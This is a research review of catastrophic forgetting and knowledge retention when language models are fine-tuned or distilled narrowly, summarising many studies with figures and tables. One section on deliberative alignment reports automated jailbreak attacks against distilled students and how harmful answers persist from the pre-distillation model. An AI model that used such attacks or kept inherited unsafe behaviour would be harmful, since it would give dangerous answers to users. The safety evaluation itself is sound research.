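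When b had been rare in pretraining and the shortcut was reliable, accuracy at counting a's collapsed during fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues pruned the network, searching for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability, and performance on the new task fell as it returned. They also trained probes (simple linear classifiers) to read the number of a's from the network's internal values after each layer. In most cases the probes could still find it, with much the same pattern across layers as in the pretrained network. The fine-tuned network was evidently still counting a's and changing the result before the output. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition on top of an existing ability a "wrapper".

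They also tested relearning speed by training the fine-tuned networks to count a's again. The ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when b had been common in pretraining, but took about 3,000 when b had been rare, which was the case where the ability had seemed most thoroughly lost. A comparison network, pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the earlier training saved only about a third of the steps in the rare case.

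Researchers got a similar result with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps.

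The wrapper finding depends on a low learning rate, and the best evidence for it comes from rates a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probes did worse when b had been rare in pretraining, so some of the internal computation had changed. The counting task is also a special case, because the old ability was nearly what the new task required. Radiology doesn't require knowledge of Roman history, so training a radiology specialist wouldn't build a wrapper around that knowledge. The loss argument gives reason to expect that training would leave such knowledge mostly alone, but the counting experiment doesn't test that.

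Some later work on full-sized language models suggests the same. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which fine-tuning on narrow data had changed a model's behaviour surprisingly widely. In many of them, fine-tuning had essentially added the same vector to the model's internal values for every input, and training such a vector directly had the same effect. A single vector can push a model towards a concept it already has, but it can hardly rewrite what the model knows. However, a general concept was enough to solve these tasks, and a specialist that has to learn new skills from 50 million tokens presumably needs more than one vector.

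When Joshi, Srebro and Malach fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), most of the forgetting appeared in tests that require the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice exams stayed comparatively stable. Fine-tuning may damage the ability to produce answers more than the knowledge behind them, but this is only weak evidence because the two kinds of test also cover different abilities.

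### Learning rate, training time and adapters

Rofin and colleagues found the same effect of learning rate in four language models with a billion parameters each. Among fine-tuned versions that had reached the same training loss, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on off-task tests, and their internal features had moved further from those of the base model.

The researchers traced this to individual training steps. Doubling the step size roughly doubled how far the features moved but less than doubled the drop in loss. Training in large steps therefore changes the student's features more for the same progress on the task.

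In Marek and colleagues' experiments, once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of training steps needed and did not reduce forgetting further. Training longer at a fixed learning rate usually increases forgetting, as *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports for both code and mathematics. But stopping early does not reliably prevent forgetting, because in Joshi and colleagues' experiments severe forgetting began early in training.

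Developers can also restrict which changes are possible. The most popular method is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + B·A

B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension r is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. As long as nobody merges the addition into W, a developer can remove it to recover the exact base model.

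A model can still forget while LoRA's added weights are in place. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that training on code caused much less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. On mathematics, LoRA with a rank of 256 caused nearly as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. Training on a collection of mathematical web pages, made up mostly of English sentences, caused the least forgetting, perhaps because the collection resembled the pretraining text.

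LoRA usually makes an update less disruptive, but a low rank alone doesn't protect off-task knowledge. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less, so learning less doesn't fully explain the difference. But at high learning rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, and Marek and colleagues found a case in which it both learned less and forgot more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports a substantial loss with plain LoRA. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier abilities reduced this loss by about four percentage points, but stronger penalties slowed the learning of the new task.

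### The teacher's text and the student's own

In the two-weight model, interference grows with the student's initial error. The equivalent error in a language model is assigning a low probability to the teacher's next token. If the student assigns that token a probability p, the training signal on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.99 when p is 0.01.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to tokens where the model is confident of one continuation but the training text has another. These tokens are common in text from outside sources but rare in text the model generates itself. When the researchers removed from the loss the tokens that were in the lowest 15% for both probability and the model's uncertainty, forgetting nearly vanished on their benchmarks.

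This suggests that a student should forget less if it learns from its own outputs, which is called on-policy training. Reinforcement learning works this way because it rewards answers the model wrote itself. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) distilled a safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher into a 3-billion-parameter student. The student trained on its own outputs kept its original accuracy on medical questions and scored about 4 points higher than a student not trained on its own outputs.

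Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed a general rule. They measured how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p₀‖p) = Σ_y p₀(y) · log(p₀(y) / p(y))

Here p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning, and the result is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. Forgetting depends on this number, whichever training method produced it.

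One test used a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. The network was then fine-tuned only to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

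A made-up example shows why on-policy training keeps the divergence small. Suppose a network is shown a 4, and any even digit counts as a correct answer. It gives a probability of 60% to "4", 20% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can drop the wrong answers and scale up the rest, which gives 75% to "4" and 25% to "8". A teacher that labels every even digit "8" pushes the network towards 100% for "8". Both results are always correct, but the reinforcement learning result is closer to the starting point, with a divergence of 0.22 compared with 1.61 for the teacher's. These figures measure the divergence in the other direction, KL(p‖p₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own answers in this way gives the always-correct distribution closest to the starting point.

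"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" also describes a network trained on correct labels chosen to keep its divergence from the original model as small as possible. This network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so reduced forgetting isn't unique to reinforcement learning. But the paper acknowledges that it can't explain why a shift on the new task should disturb older knowledge.

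The rule has held up only partly. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Joshi and colleagues then questioned how much on-policy training matters. When they taught a model to use software tools from fixed example answers, it scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on earlier abilities with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, training on fixed answers was competitive with an on-policy method on two of three tasks. On the third, questions from the American bar exam, the on-policy method caused about half as much forgetting. It was also less sensitive to poorly chosen learning rates, though it could still cause severe forgetting.

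Joshi and colleagues compared runs with a great deal of forgetting to runs with less, and saw no difference in how far the weights moved. The two-weight model makes this less surprising, because a large change does no harm off-task if it is in a direction that off-task answers don't depend on.

The strongest evidence against the rule comes from distillation. *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained base models on mathematics problems with several kinds of teacher. The table compares two of these teachers for the same student, Qwen2.5 7B, which trained on its own outputs with both. The shifts are in hundredths of a nat, measured with a symmetric variant of the KL divergence.

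| Teacher | Shift on mathematics | Shift off-task | Change in off-task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B base model | 0.61 | 1.00 | −2.70 |
| The student's own base model after reinforcement learning on mathematics | 4.22 | 0.47 | −0.24 |

With the second teacher, a retrained copy of the student, the student's predictions on mathematics moved seven times as far as with the first, yet it forgot less than a tenth as much. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first teacher, a different base model, differs from the student in many ways unrelated to mathematics. Because the student uses the same weights for all its answers, imitating that teacher on mathematics problems alone may carry some of those differences into answers on other subjects. The retrained copy differs from the student only in what the mathematics training changed.

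Style is one such difference. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple one-token model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because learning to prefer one correct wording over another can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that not every stylistic habit affects forgetting. Some of their teachers began answers with "Okay" or "Alright", which the students rarely did. Ignoring the teacher's feedback on the first token raised the students' mathematics scores by 3.4 points on average but changed off-task accuracy by at most half a point.

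Across all the methods, Xu and colleagues found that changes in off-task predictions tracked forgetting more consistently than changes in on-task predictions did. Changes in off-task predictions are close to being a measure of forgetting themselves, so this finding explains less than Shenfeld and colleagues' rule would have if it had held. It does mean that a developer has to test a student off-task to find out how distillation has affected its other knowledge.

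## What does a narrowly trained model do when asked something else?

The simplest off-task test is to give a specialist a request outside its domain. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model only on poems and then asks it for a soup recipe. The model might write a poem about soup, produce gibberish because the request resembles nothing in its recent training, or write the recipe. The training loss could be the same in all three cases.

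Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first direct test in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. They took two base models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B, and fine-tuned all the weights on a single kind of task. For poetry, the prompt asked for a poem with a given title and the answer was the poem. For chess, the prompt gave two players' ratings and the answer was the list of moves in a game between them.

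For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues also gave each base model ordinary instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on good answers to a wide range of requests, using only 1,030 examples. They then compared each specialist with the instruction-tuned version of the same base model on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. Another language model picked the better answer to each request, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. They found that base models usually win a few percent of the time, and that models with reasonable answers win more than 10%.

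| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The 23.7% appears as the poetry result in the paper's introduction, but the results table has it under mathematics.)

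Training on 374 Python snippets made Llama-2 about seven times as likely to win on requests that were mostly unrelated to Python. Every dataset except the chess one turned the base models into rough general assistants, though much weaker ones than training on 1,030 varied examples produced.

When the researchers asked how US states got their names, the models fine-tuned on Python, maths, poems and recipes all wrote about state names. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data did. The answers weren't always true (one model wrote that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent), but maths problems and recipes don't cover the subject, so the material must have come from pretraining.

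### Why the chess models kept playing chess

Almost everything the chess models wrote was a chess game, including their answer about state names. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games start in so few ways. A model can learn to give the usual first move a high probability whatever the prompt contains, and once it has written "1. e4", the most likely continuation is more chess. A poem or a maths solution can start in countless ways, so the model has to keep using the prompt. Another possible reason is that the chess prompts contained only two ratings and no request in ordinary English. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

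If the first explanation is right, a specialist that starts every answer with the same header might look much narrower than one that writes free text, even if it knows just as much.

The other specialists stuck to their training task when a request resembled it. Hewitt and colleagues measured this for a model fine-tuned on maths problems. They used embeddings of whole texts to score how similar each of about 1,000 general requests was to the maths problems. They then scored whether the model's answer was closer to a maths solution or to a general answer. When a request closely resembled the training problems, the model used the training data's style and particular notation. It answered most others normally but often ended with four hash signs and a whole number, which is how the maths solutions mark their final result.

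A specialist model's general abilities are easy to overlook. It behaves like a general assistant only when a request is far from its training task and the developer hasn't trained it to decline such requests.

### What the base model was missing

Hewitt and colleagues found that base models already have much of the skill needed to carry out tasks they weren't fine-tuned on. They fine-tuned both base models on the 1,030 varied answers alone, without the requests they responded to. These models won 43.3% (Llama-2) and 43.7% (OLMo) of their comparisons with the instruction-tuned models. Some answers begin by rephrasing the request, which could have revealed it, but removing the rephrasings from OLMo's training data left the win rate almost unchanged.

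The researchers also checked whether base models can match answers to requests. They took pairs of requests and tested whether

p(own answer | request) > p(other request's answer | request)

This held 80.4% of the time for the Llama-2 base model and 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The figures for OLMo were 74.5% and 74.3%. Base models can evidently distinguish fitting answers from unfitting ones about as well as instruction-tuned models can. They don't produce the fitting answer because they assign a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as a continuation of the request.

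If so, a small general push away from that other text might be enough. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues left the Llama-2 weights alone and wrote three rules that adjust its next-token probabilities. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a token's score, r, and the probability of token w after text x becomes

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One rule raises the score of the token that ends the answer, in proportion to the answer's length. The score reaches 3 after 50 tokens, which multiplies the relative probability of stopping by 20, and 12 after 200 tokens, which multiplies it by more than 160,000. Another rule subtracts 1.5 from every token already used, which cuts its relative probability to less than a quarter. The last rule changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. For example, it makes "I" about 150 times less likely, because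 the base model tended to use it to start a mistaken refusal.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of its comparisons, slightly more than it won after fine-tuning on maths. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, to 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and to 16.3% without the changes to fixed tokens.

The rules contain no facts, so all the content of the answers came from the base model. The rules show how small the gap is between a base model and a rough general assistant, which makes it less surprising that training on poems can accidentally close part of it. But Hewitt and colleagues tuned the rules by hand and didn't check whether fine-tuning on poems makes similar changes. The answers were also fairly rough, and the researchers consider only one of the paper's three examples really good.

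*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* gives a way to measure how much a base model is missing. The hypothesis in the title is that models learn most of what they know in pretraining and that later training merely brings it out. To make this precise, the paper defines the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ and a target score δ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it can use θ

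The program may contain a prompt, training examples or a few new weights, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but any program that works gives an upper limit. With access to SmolLM3 3B or Olmo 3, some mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks needed a program as short as 151 kilobytes.

However, the programs needed to bring a pretrained model to its best performance were typically megabytes or gigabytes long, and short programs were enough only after post-training. This fits the win rates above. A little narrow training can get a base model to answer general requests, but not nearly as well as a model trained for that purpose.

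### Facts that depend on the wording

A specialist may also fail to answer a question correctly even when it has learned the answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught small models the capitals of fictional countries. The detailed experiments used a model with 410 million parameters, and the main result held in models with up to 1.5 billion.

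In the first stage of training, one group of models was trained on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including questions, dialogues and commands, while another group was trained on the same capitals only as statements. In the second stage, both groups learned 1,000 new capitals from statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". Both could then complete that sentence correctly for over 99% of the new countries tested. But when given the prompt "- Capital of X:", which was absent from both groups' training data, the first group answered correctly 97.7% of the time and the second group never did. Training the second group four times as long didn't help.

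The weights still contained the missing answers. For the second group, changing the end of the prompt from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from zero to 94.8%. Jang and colleagues got 96.3% with the original prompt by replacing the internal state just before the answer with the one that the familiar sentence produces. A low score on one off-task prompt is therefore weak evidence that a specialist lacks the knowledge.

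The study also suggests one way that training on narrow data could make other knowledge easier to retrieve. Models that practised on currencies retrieved capitals with an average accuracy of 94.4% across two unfamiliar prompts, compared with 1.2% for models that had seen only statements. Even practice on capitals with the wrong answers gave 68.1%. A specialist trained on radiology questions and answers might likewise get better at answering questions about history.

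In these experiments, though, the practice usually came before the facts, while a specialist learns its facts in pretraining and practises afterwards. The order may not matter much, since Jang and colleagues found nearly the same benefit when they presented some of the new facts in several forms during the second stage. But a base model has already been trained on most common facts in many forms, so it has less to gain from practice than a model trained only on statements.

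### Newer models and human judges

The experiment with poems and chess games has several weaknesses. Its judge was a language model, which may rate a fluent answer above a correct one. The win rates are relative to a fairly basic assistant, not a commercial one. The datasets had at most 1,000 examples, whereas a developer might distil a specialist on 50,000. That much training on one task could make a model stick to it more. The training examples also weren't a teacher's answers to a transfer set, so this was narrow fine-tuning and not distillation in the strict sense.

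Llama-2 and OLMo are also old models, and their pretraining data could have included instructions. Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. It behaved much like Llama-2, so hidden instruction data is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Current small models such as Qwen3, whose pretraining data includes synthetic text, should answer general questions at least as readily after narrow training.

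An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tested fine-tuning on answers without requests. They used newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, three datasets, and both human judges and an AI judge. Averaged over the datasets, the judges found 84% of answers acceptable from the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter version.

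These models also kept most of their knowledge. Gemma 2 9B scored 69.0 on MMLU before fine-tuning, 64.4 after training on answers alone and 65.2 after ordinary instruction tuning. But they followed detailed instructions less well than instruction-tuned models. On a test that checks each requirement in a request separately, Llama 3.1 8B met 69% of the requirements after training on answers alone and 77% after instruction tuning.

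In another experiment, An and colleagues added refusals to the training answers. Each refusal explained which safety rule the request would break, but the training data did not include the request. The trained model refused unsafe requests almost as often as one trained on matched pairs of requests and answers, so it must already have been able to recognise the kinds of request the rules describe.

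These results resolve the doubt about AI judges, at least for training on answers alone. But the answers covered many subjects, so the results don't replicate the single-task experiment. There is strong but indirect evidence that a small base model from 2025 or 2026, fine-tuned only on, say, radiology reports, would also answer general questions. Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to safety-test any model adapted to one task the same way they would test a general-purpose chatbot.

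### Correct answers to untrained questions

Individual facts in a model's general answers are hard to trace to pretraining, because the model could make up much of what it writes. Arbitrary codes are easier to trace, because seeing some of them gives a model little help in guessing another. For example, the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of terms for what genes and their products do, gives each term a seven-digit identifier. The one for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739.

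In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 of these terms for 20 epochs (passes over the data) and held back another 400. The model could already give the right code for 21 of the held-back terms before fine-tuning. It gave the right code for 22 of the other 379 (5.8%) after at least one epoch.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model for each code 50 times, with random sampling, and counted the code as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. About 40 of the 379 terms met this criterion. Hardly any of the others became correct. At any given point in the training, a term with latent knowledge was on average nearly 14 times as likely to become correct as one without. This figure is imprecise because there were so few successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about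 4 to 43.

Fine-tuning on some codes therefore brought out others that the model half knew, but it also disrupted codes the model had known outright. Of the 43 terms across both halves that it got right at the start, 24 went wrong at least once, and terms missing from the training data were far more likely to do so. Both counts are high because a term was included if its answer changed at even one epoch. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so this isn't a clean test of what a base model passes on. Still, the experiment shows that even training on narrow lists of codes can change which off-task facts a model gives by default.

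The same researchers trained the model on 800 terms from a second catalogue, which covers signs of disease. The model learned the codes it already had latent knowledge of in 2.9 epochs on average and the others in 11.4, so inherited knowledge also helped with the training task.

### Paris, Munich and the crab

A specialist can also use inherited knowledge without stating it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, designed a task that shows this. They took facts, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned models on sentences about a fictional book in which Paris has a crab as its emblem, and tested them on places left out of training, such as Munich.

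The training sentences never mentioned continents, so a model that answers "crab" for Munich must be using something it learned in pretraining about what Paris and Munich have in common. A student trained from scratch on the same sentences would have no basis for choosing one animal over another.

The experiment covered 70 kinds of fact, called relations, in 11 models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Several of the models were recent, including Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.8 27B. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but accuracy on new cases varied widely between relations.

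To find out why, Mehri and Schütze measured how easily they could read each relation from the model before fine-tuning. They took the model's internal state at the last token of a name such as "Paris", compressed it to 16 numbers, z, and fitted a linear classifier:

predicted probabilities = softmax(W·z + b)

Here W and b are the classifier's fitted weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities as in the distillation formula at temperature 1. They tested the classifier on names it had not seen. The score for how linearly readable the relation is equals the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

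Within each model, this score correlated with accuracy on the new cases after fine-tuning at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The link with readability remained strong, at 0.70 to 0.82, after the researchers adjusted for that ability, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names occur in a large body of pretraining text. Replacing the animals with other kinds of words made almost no difference.

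The errors followed a similar pattern. If a fine-tuned model gives Munich the animal for Asia, its answer translates back to "Asia", which can be compared with the classifier's answers. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors at random. For the pretrained model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%. Most errors remain unexplained, but the classifier clearly picks up something that fine-tuning also uses.

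This evidence is correlational, since Mehri and Schütze didn't test the effect of making any relation more or less readable. The success on new cases is harder to dispute. If a company trains a model to assign internal product codes, the model will presumably use whatever it knows about the products to code new ones, even if that knowledge appears nowhere in the training data. A test that only asks the model to recite facts can miss how its general knowledge helps it as a specialist, because reciting a fact and building on it turned out to be partly separate abilities.

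### Habits as well as facts

A student can also inherit behaviour that its developer is trying to remove. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied deliberative alignment, a safety method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A teacher receives a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the student learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers without seeing the rules. The experiments covered 6 students, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 7 teachers.

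The students learned to reason about safety, and this made some of them much harder to manipulate. An automated attack that keeps rephrasing a harmful request succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B 68% of the time after ordinary instruction tuning and 18% after the distillation. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. All the students still gave some harmful answers, often after reasoning as the teacher had taught them. Many of the requests that had produced a harmful answer on a single try produced a safe one more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

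Pathmanathan and Huang trace the harmful answers to the student as it was before distillation. They compared the distilled student's internal state at the end of each answer with the original student's internal state on the same text. These states were more alike for harmful answers than for safe ones. The two models' next-token probabilities also diverged less on harmful answers, though this signal was noisier.

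They then used the finding to choose among eight sampled answers, taking the one for which the distilled student's internal state was least like the original's. Compared with taking a single answer, this cut the rate of harmful answers by 28 to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. Picking one of the eight at random made almost no difference. The method still worked after another round of reinforcement learning for safety, with average reductions of 22 to 48%, so the extra training hadn't removed the inherited behaviour either.

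The success of the selection method doesn't prove where the harmful answers come from. Distillation added the safe refusals, so they would look less like the original student's answers even if the harmful ones had some other cause. The six students had also been instruction-tuned before distillation, so the unsafe behaviour could date from that stage instead of from pretraining. Even so, the simplest reading is that distillation added a new behaviour without removing the old one, and that chance partly determines which one appears in a given answer.

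This may be less of a problem for ordinary specialists. When Pathmanathan and Huang applied the same selection method to ordinary instruction-tuned models, using their base models for comparison, the rate of harmful answers changed by less than 3%. They suggest that the mixture of old and new behaviour may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason. If so, a specialist distilled from a reasoning teacher would be more at risk than one trained on short answers.

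Useful abilities didn't always survive as well as the unsafe behaviour did. Qwen2.5 14B, the largest student, lost between 48% and 57% of its performance on general tests when it learned from the reasoning of the smallest teacher, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

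## How much general knowledge is lost in narrow training?

Narrowly trained models rarely lose as much as Pathmanathan and Huang's largest student did. Many score within a few points of their starting model on general exams, and some score higher. But a model may have lost some of its earlier knowledge even if its average score changes little.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before narrow training and 70 afterwards. It may have lost 10 correct answers, or it may have lost 25 and gained 15. The average falls by 10 points in both cases, because

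accuracy before − accuracy after = share lost − share gained

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that such gains and losses shouldn't cancel out, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. So they compare a model's answers question by question. Their raw measure of forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that the model gets right before training and wrong after it.

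### Correcting for lucky guesses

Most of the exams are multiple-choice, so some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues subtract the losses they would expect from luck:

F_true = max(F − F_chance, 0)

F_chance = (1 − a_pre) / (k − 1) · (1 − a_post)

Here a_pre and a_post are the model's accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks an option at random.

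Take the fall from 80% to 70% on a test with four options. A model that guesses gets one answer right for every three it gets wrong. It got 20% wrong before training, so about 6.7% of its answers were right by luck. After training it gets 30% of all questions wrong, and the formula applies that rate to the lucky answers:

F_chance = 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 0.02

If the model lost 10 correct answers in 100 and gained none, its chance-adjusted forgetting is 10 − 2 = 8 points. If it lost 25 and gained 15, the figure is 23. The preprint and the conference version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), both give about 6% for the first example, which doesn't follow from their formula.

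The amount a model can forget depends on how much it knew. With guesses removed, that is

F_max = (k · a_pre − 1) / (k − 1)

or 73.3% in the example. A loss of 8 points is therefore about 11% of what the model knew.

The correction for luck is probably too small. If the model has to guess again on a question it didn't know, it will be wrong 75% of the time, not the 30% used in the correction. Luck would then explain 5 of the 10 lost points instead of 2.

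The models also choose their words partly at random in these tests, so a model's answers can change between runs without any training. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives some idea of the size of this effect. Harmon and colleagues think its extra training left it largely unchanged, yet it newly answered 1.3% of the questions wrong and 1.4% right. Smaller models are probably less consistent, so a loss of 2 or 3 points in one of them may mean very little.

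### Coding and maths models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the models they started from, using 12 public benchmarks divided into about 100 smaller tests. The table shows some of the preprint's results. Qwen2.5 Coder and Qwen2.5 Math are base models that Alibaba trained further on large collections of code or mathematics. DeepSeek made the two R1-Distill models by distilling its large reasoning model, R1. Nvidia trained the Nemotron code model and OpenMath2 on worked solutions. The last column shows the loss as a share of the starting model's knowledge.

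| Model | Lost (points) | Gained (points) | Known before (%) | Share of known answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 6.8 | 5.1 | 50.9 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 8.0 | 4.2 | 71.8 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 | 74.6 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 | 21% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 50.1 | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 54.5 | 17% |
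| Nemotron code 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 | 28% |
| OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 | 53% |

The conference version describes a loss of 10 to 20 points as moderate. By that standard, the Qwen coding models lost little general knowledge, Qwen2.5 Math lost a moderate amount, and OpenMath2 lost a lot.

Comparing average scores would have missed most of the loss in the coding models. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B lost 7.6 points and gained 6.2, so its average fell by only 1.4, even though about one in eight of its previously correct answers were now wrong.

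The average can rise even while a model forgets. Both R1-Distill models gained more than they lost, with the largest gains in mathematics, but each lost about a sixth of what it had known. For the Qwen student, that figure leaves out knowledge lost in an earlier round of maths training. The amount it knew at the start of the measurement matches Qwen2.5 Math rather than the general Qwen2.5 7B, so the earlier loss had already happened.

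Losses also vary by subject. In a group of subjects from prehistory to international law, Qwen2.5 Math scored 74.2% before its maths training, then lost 20.0 points and gained 1.6. On logic tests it lost 9.8 points and gained 11.9. The maths training apparently improved some of its reasoning while making it much worse at the humanities and social sciences.

Harmon and colleagues report especially large losses in two groups of tests they call "culture" and "knowledge", mainly in models trained to follow instructions or to reason. The tests cover less than these names suggest. The culture group has only two tests, one about sports and one about recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The results are too limited to show that cultural knowledge is unusually easy to lose.

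The researchers also conclude that larger models lose slightly less knowledge, but for the coding models this is true only in relative terms. In points, the loss rises from 6.8 at 3 billion parameters to 8.0 at 14 billion, then falls to 6.4 at 32 billion. As a share of the model's original knowledge, which is greater in larger coding models, the loss falls steadily with size from 13% to 9%.

### Answers that the scoring program can't read

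Some of these apparent losses reflect how the models format their answers rather than what they know. Harmon and colleagues normally gave base models a few solved examples to show them the format. When they used a plain chat prompt instead, the coding models seemed to forget far more. A coding model asked who was president of the United States might give an answer and then continue with program code, often containing further answers, so the scoring program had trouble finding the intended one.

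Nvidia's code models had a similar problem. When the options were numbers, they sometimes answered with the number instead of the requested letter. At other times they put the answer inside Python code. Qwen2.5 Math Instruct, a version of the maths model with further training, lost 21.4 of its 50.1 points, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages.

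A narrowly trained model can fail a history exam because it no longer answers exam questions properly, even if it still knows the history. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish this from forgetting the history.

### From no forgetting to a fall of 33 points

Other before-and-after studies seem to conflict. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that general capabilities fell by an average of 33.2 points across 19 fine-tuned models. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained eight models on German medical text and observed "no catastrophic forgetting". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, found a loss in between. Their model averaged 62.4 on seven general benchmarks before fine-tuning. Versions fine-tuned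 on a single domain averaged 58.8, and one fine-tuned on six domains at once averaged 55.5.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Tang and colleagues tested eight maths models, eight coding models and three that estimate the nutritional content of meals. Their general tests cover following instructions, answering in the right language, reading a passage and planning. None of these mainly tests stored facts, and the reading tests supply the text that contains the answer.

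The nutrition models show how a model can fail such tests without forgetting any facts. They learned to estimate a meal's carbohydrate, fat, protein and energy content from an English description. Given only "Hello, world!", one replied with an amount of carbohydrate. The original models recognised requests unrelated to food 98.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned models 22.6%. When the meal description was in another language and the prompt asked for an answer in that language, the models complied 77.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 1.9% after.

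These two results account for much of the average fall, but the mean fall over the other nine measures is still large, at 23.7 points.

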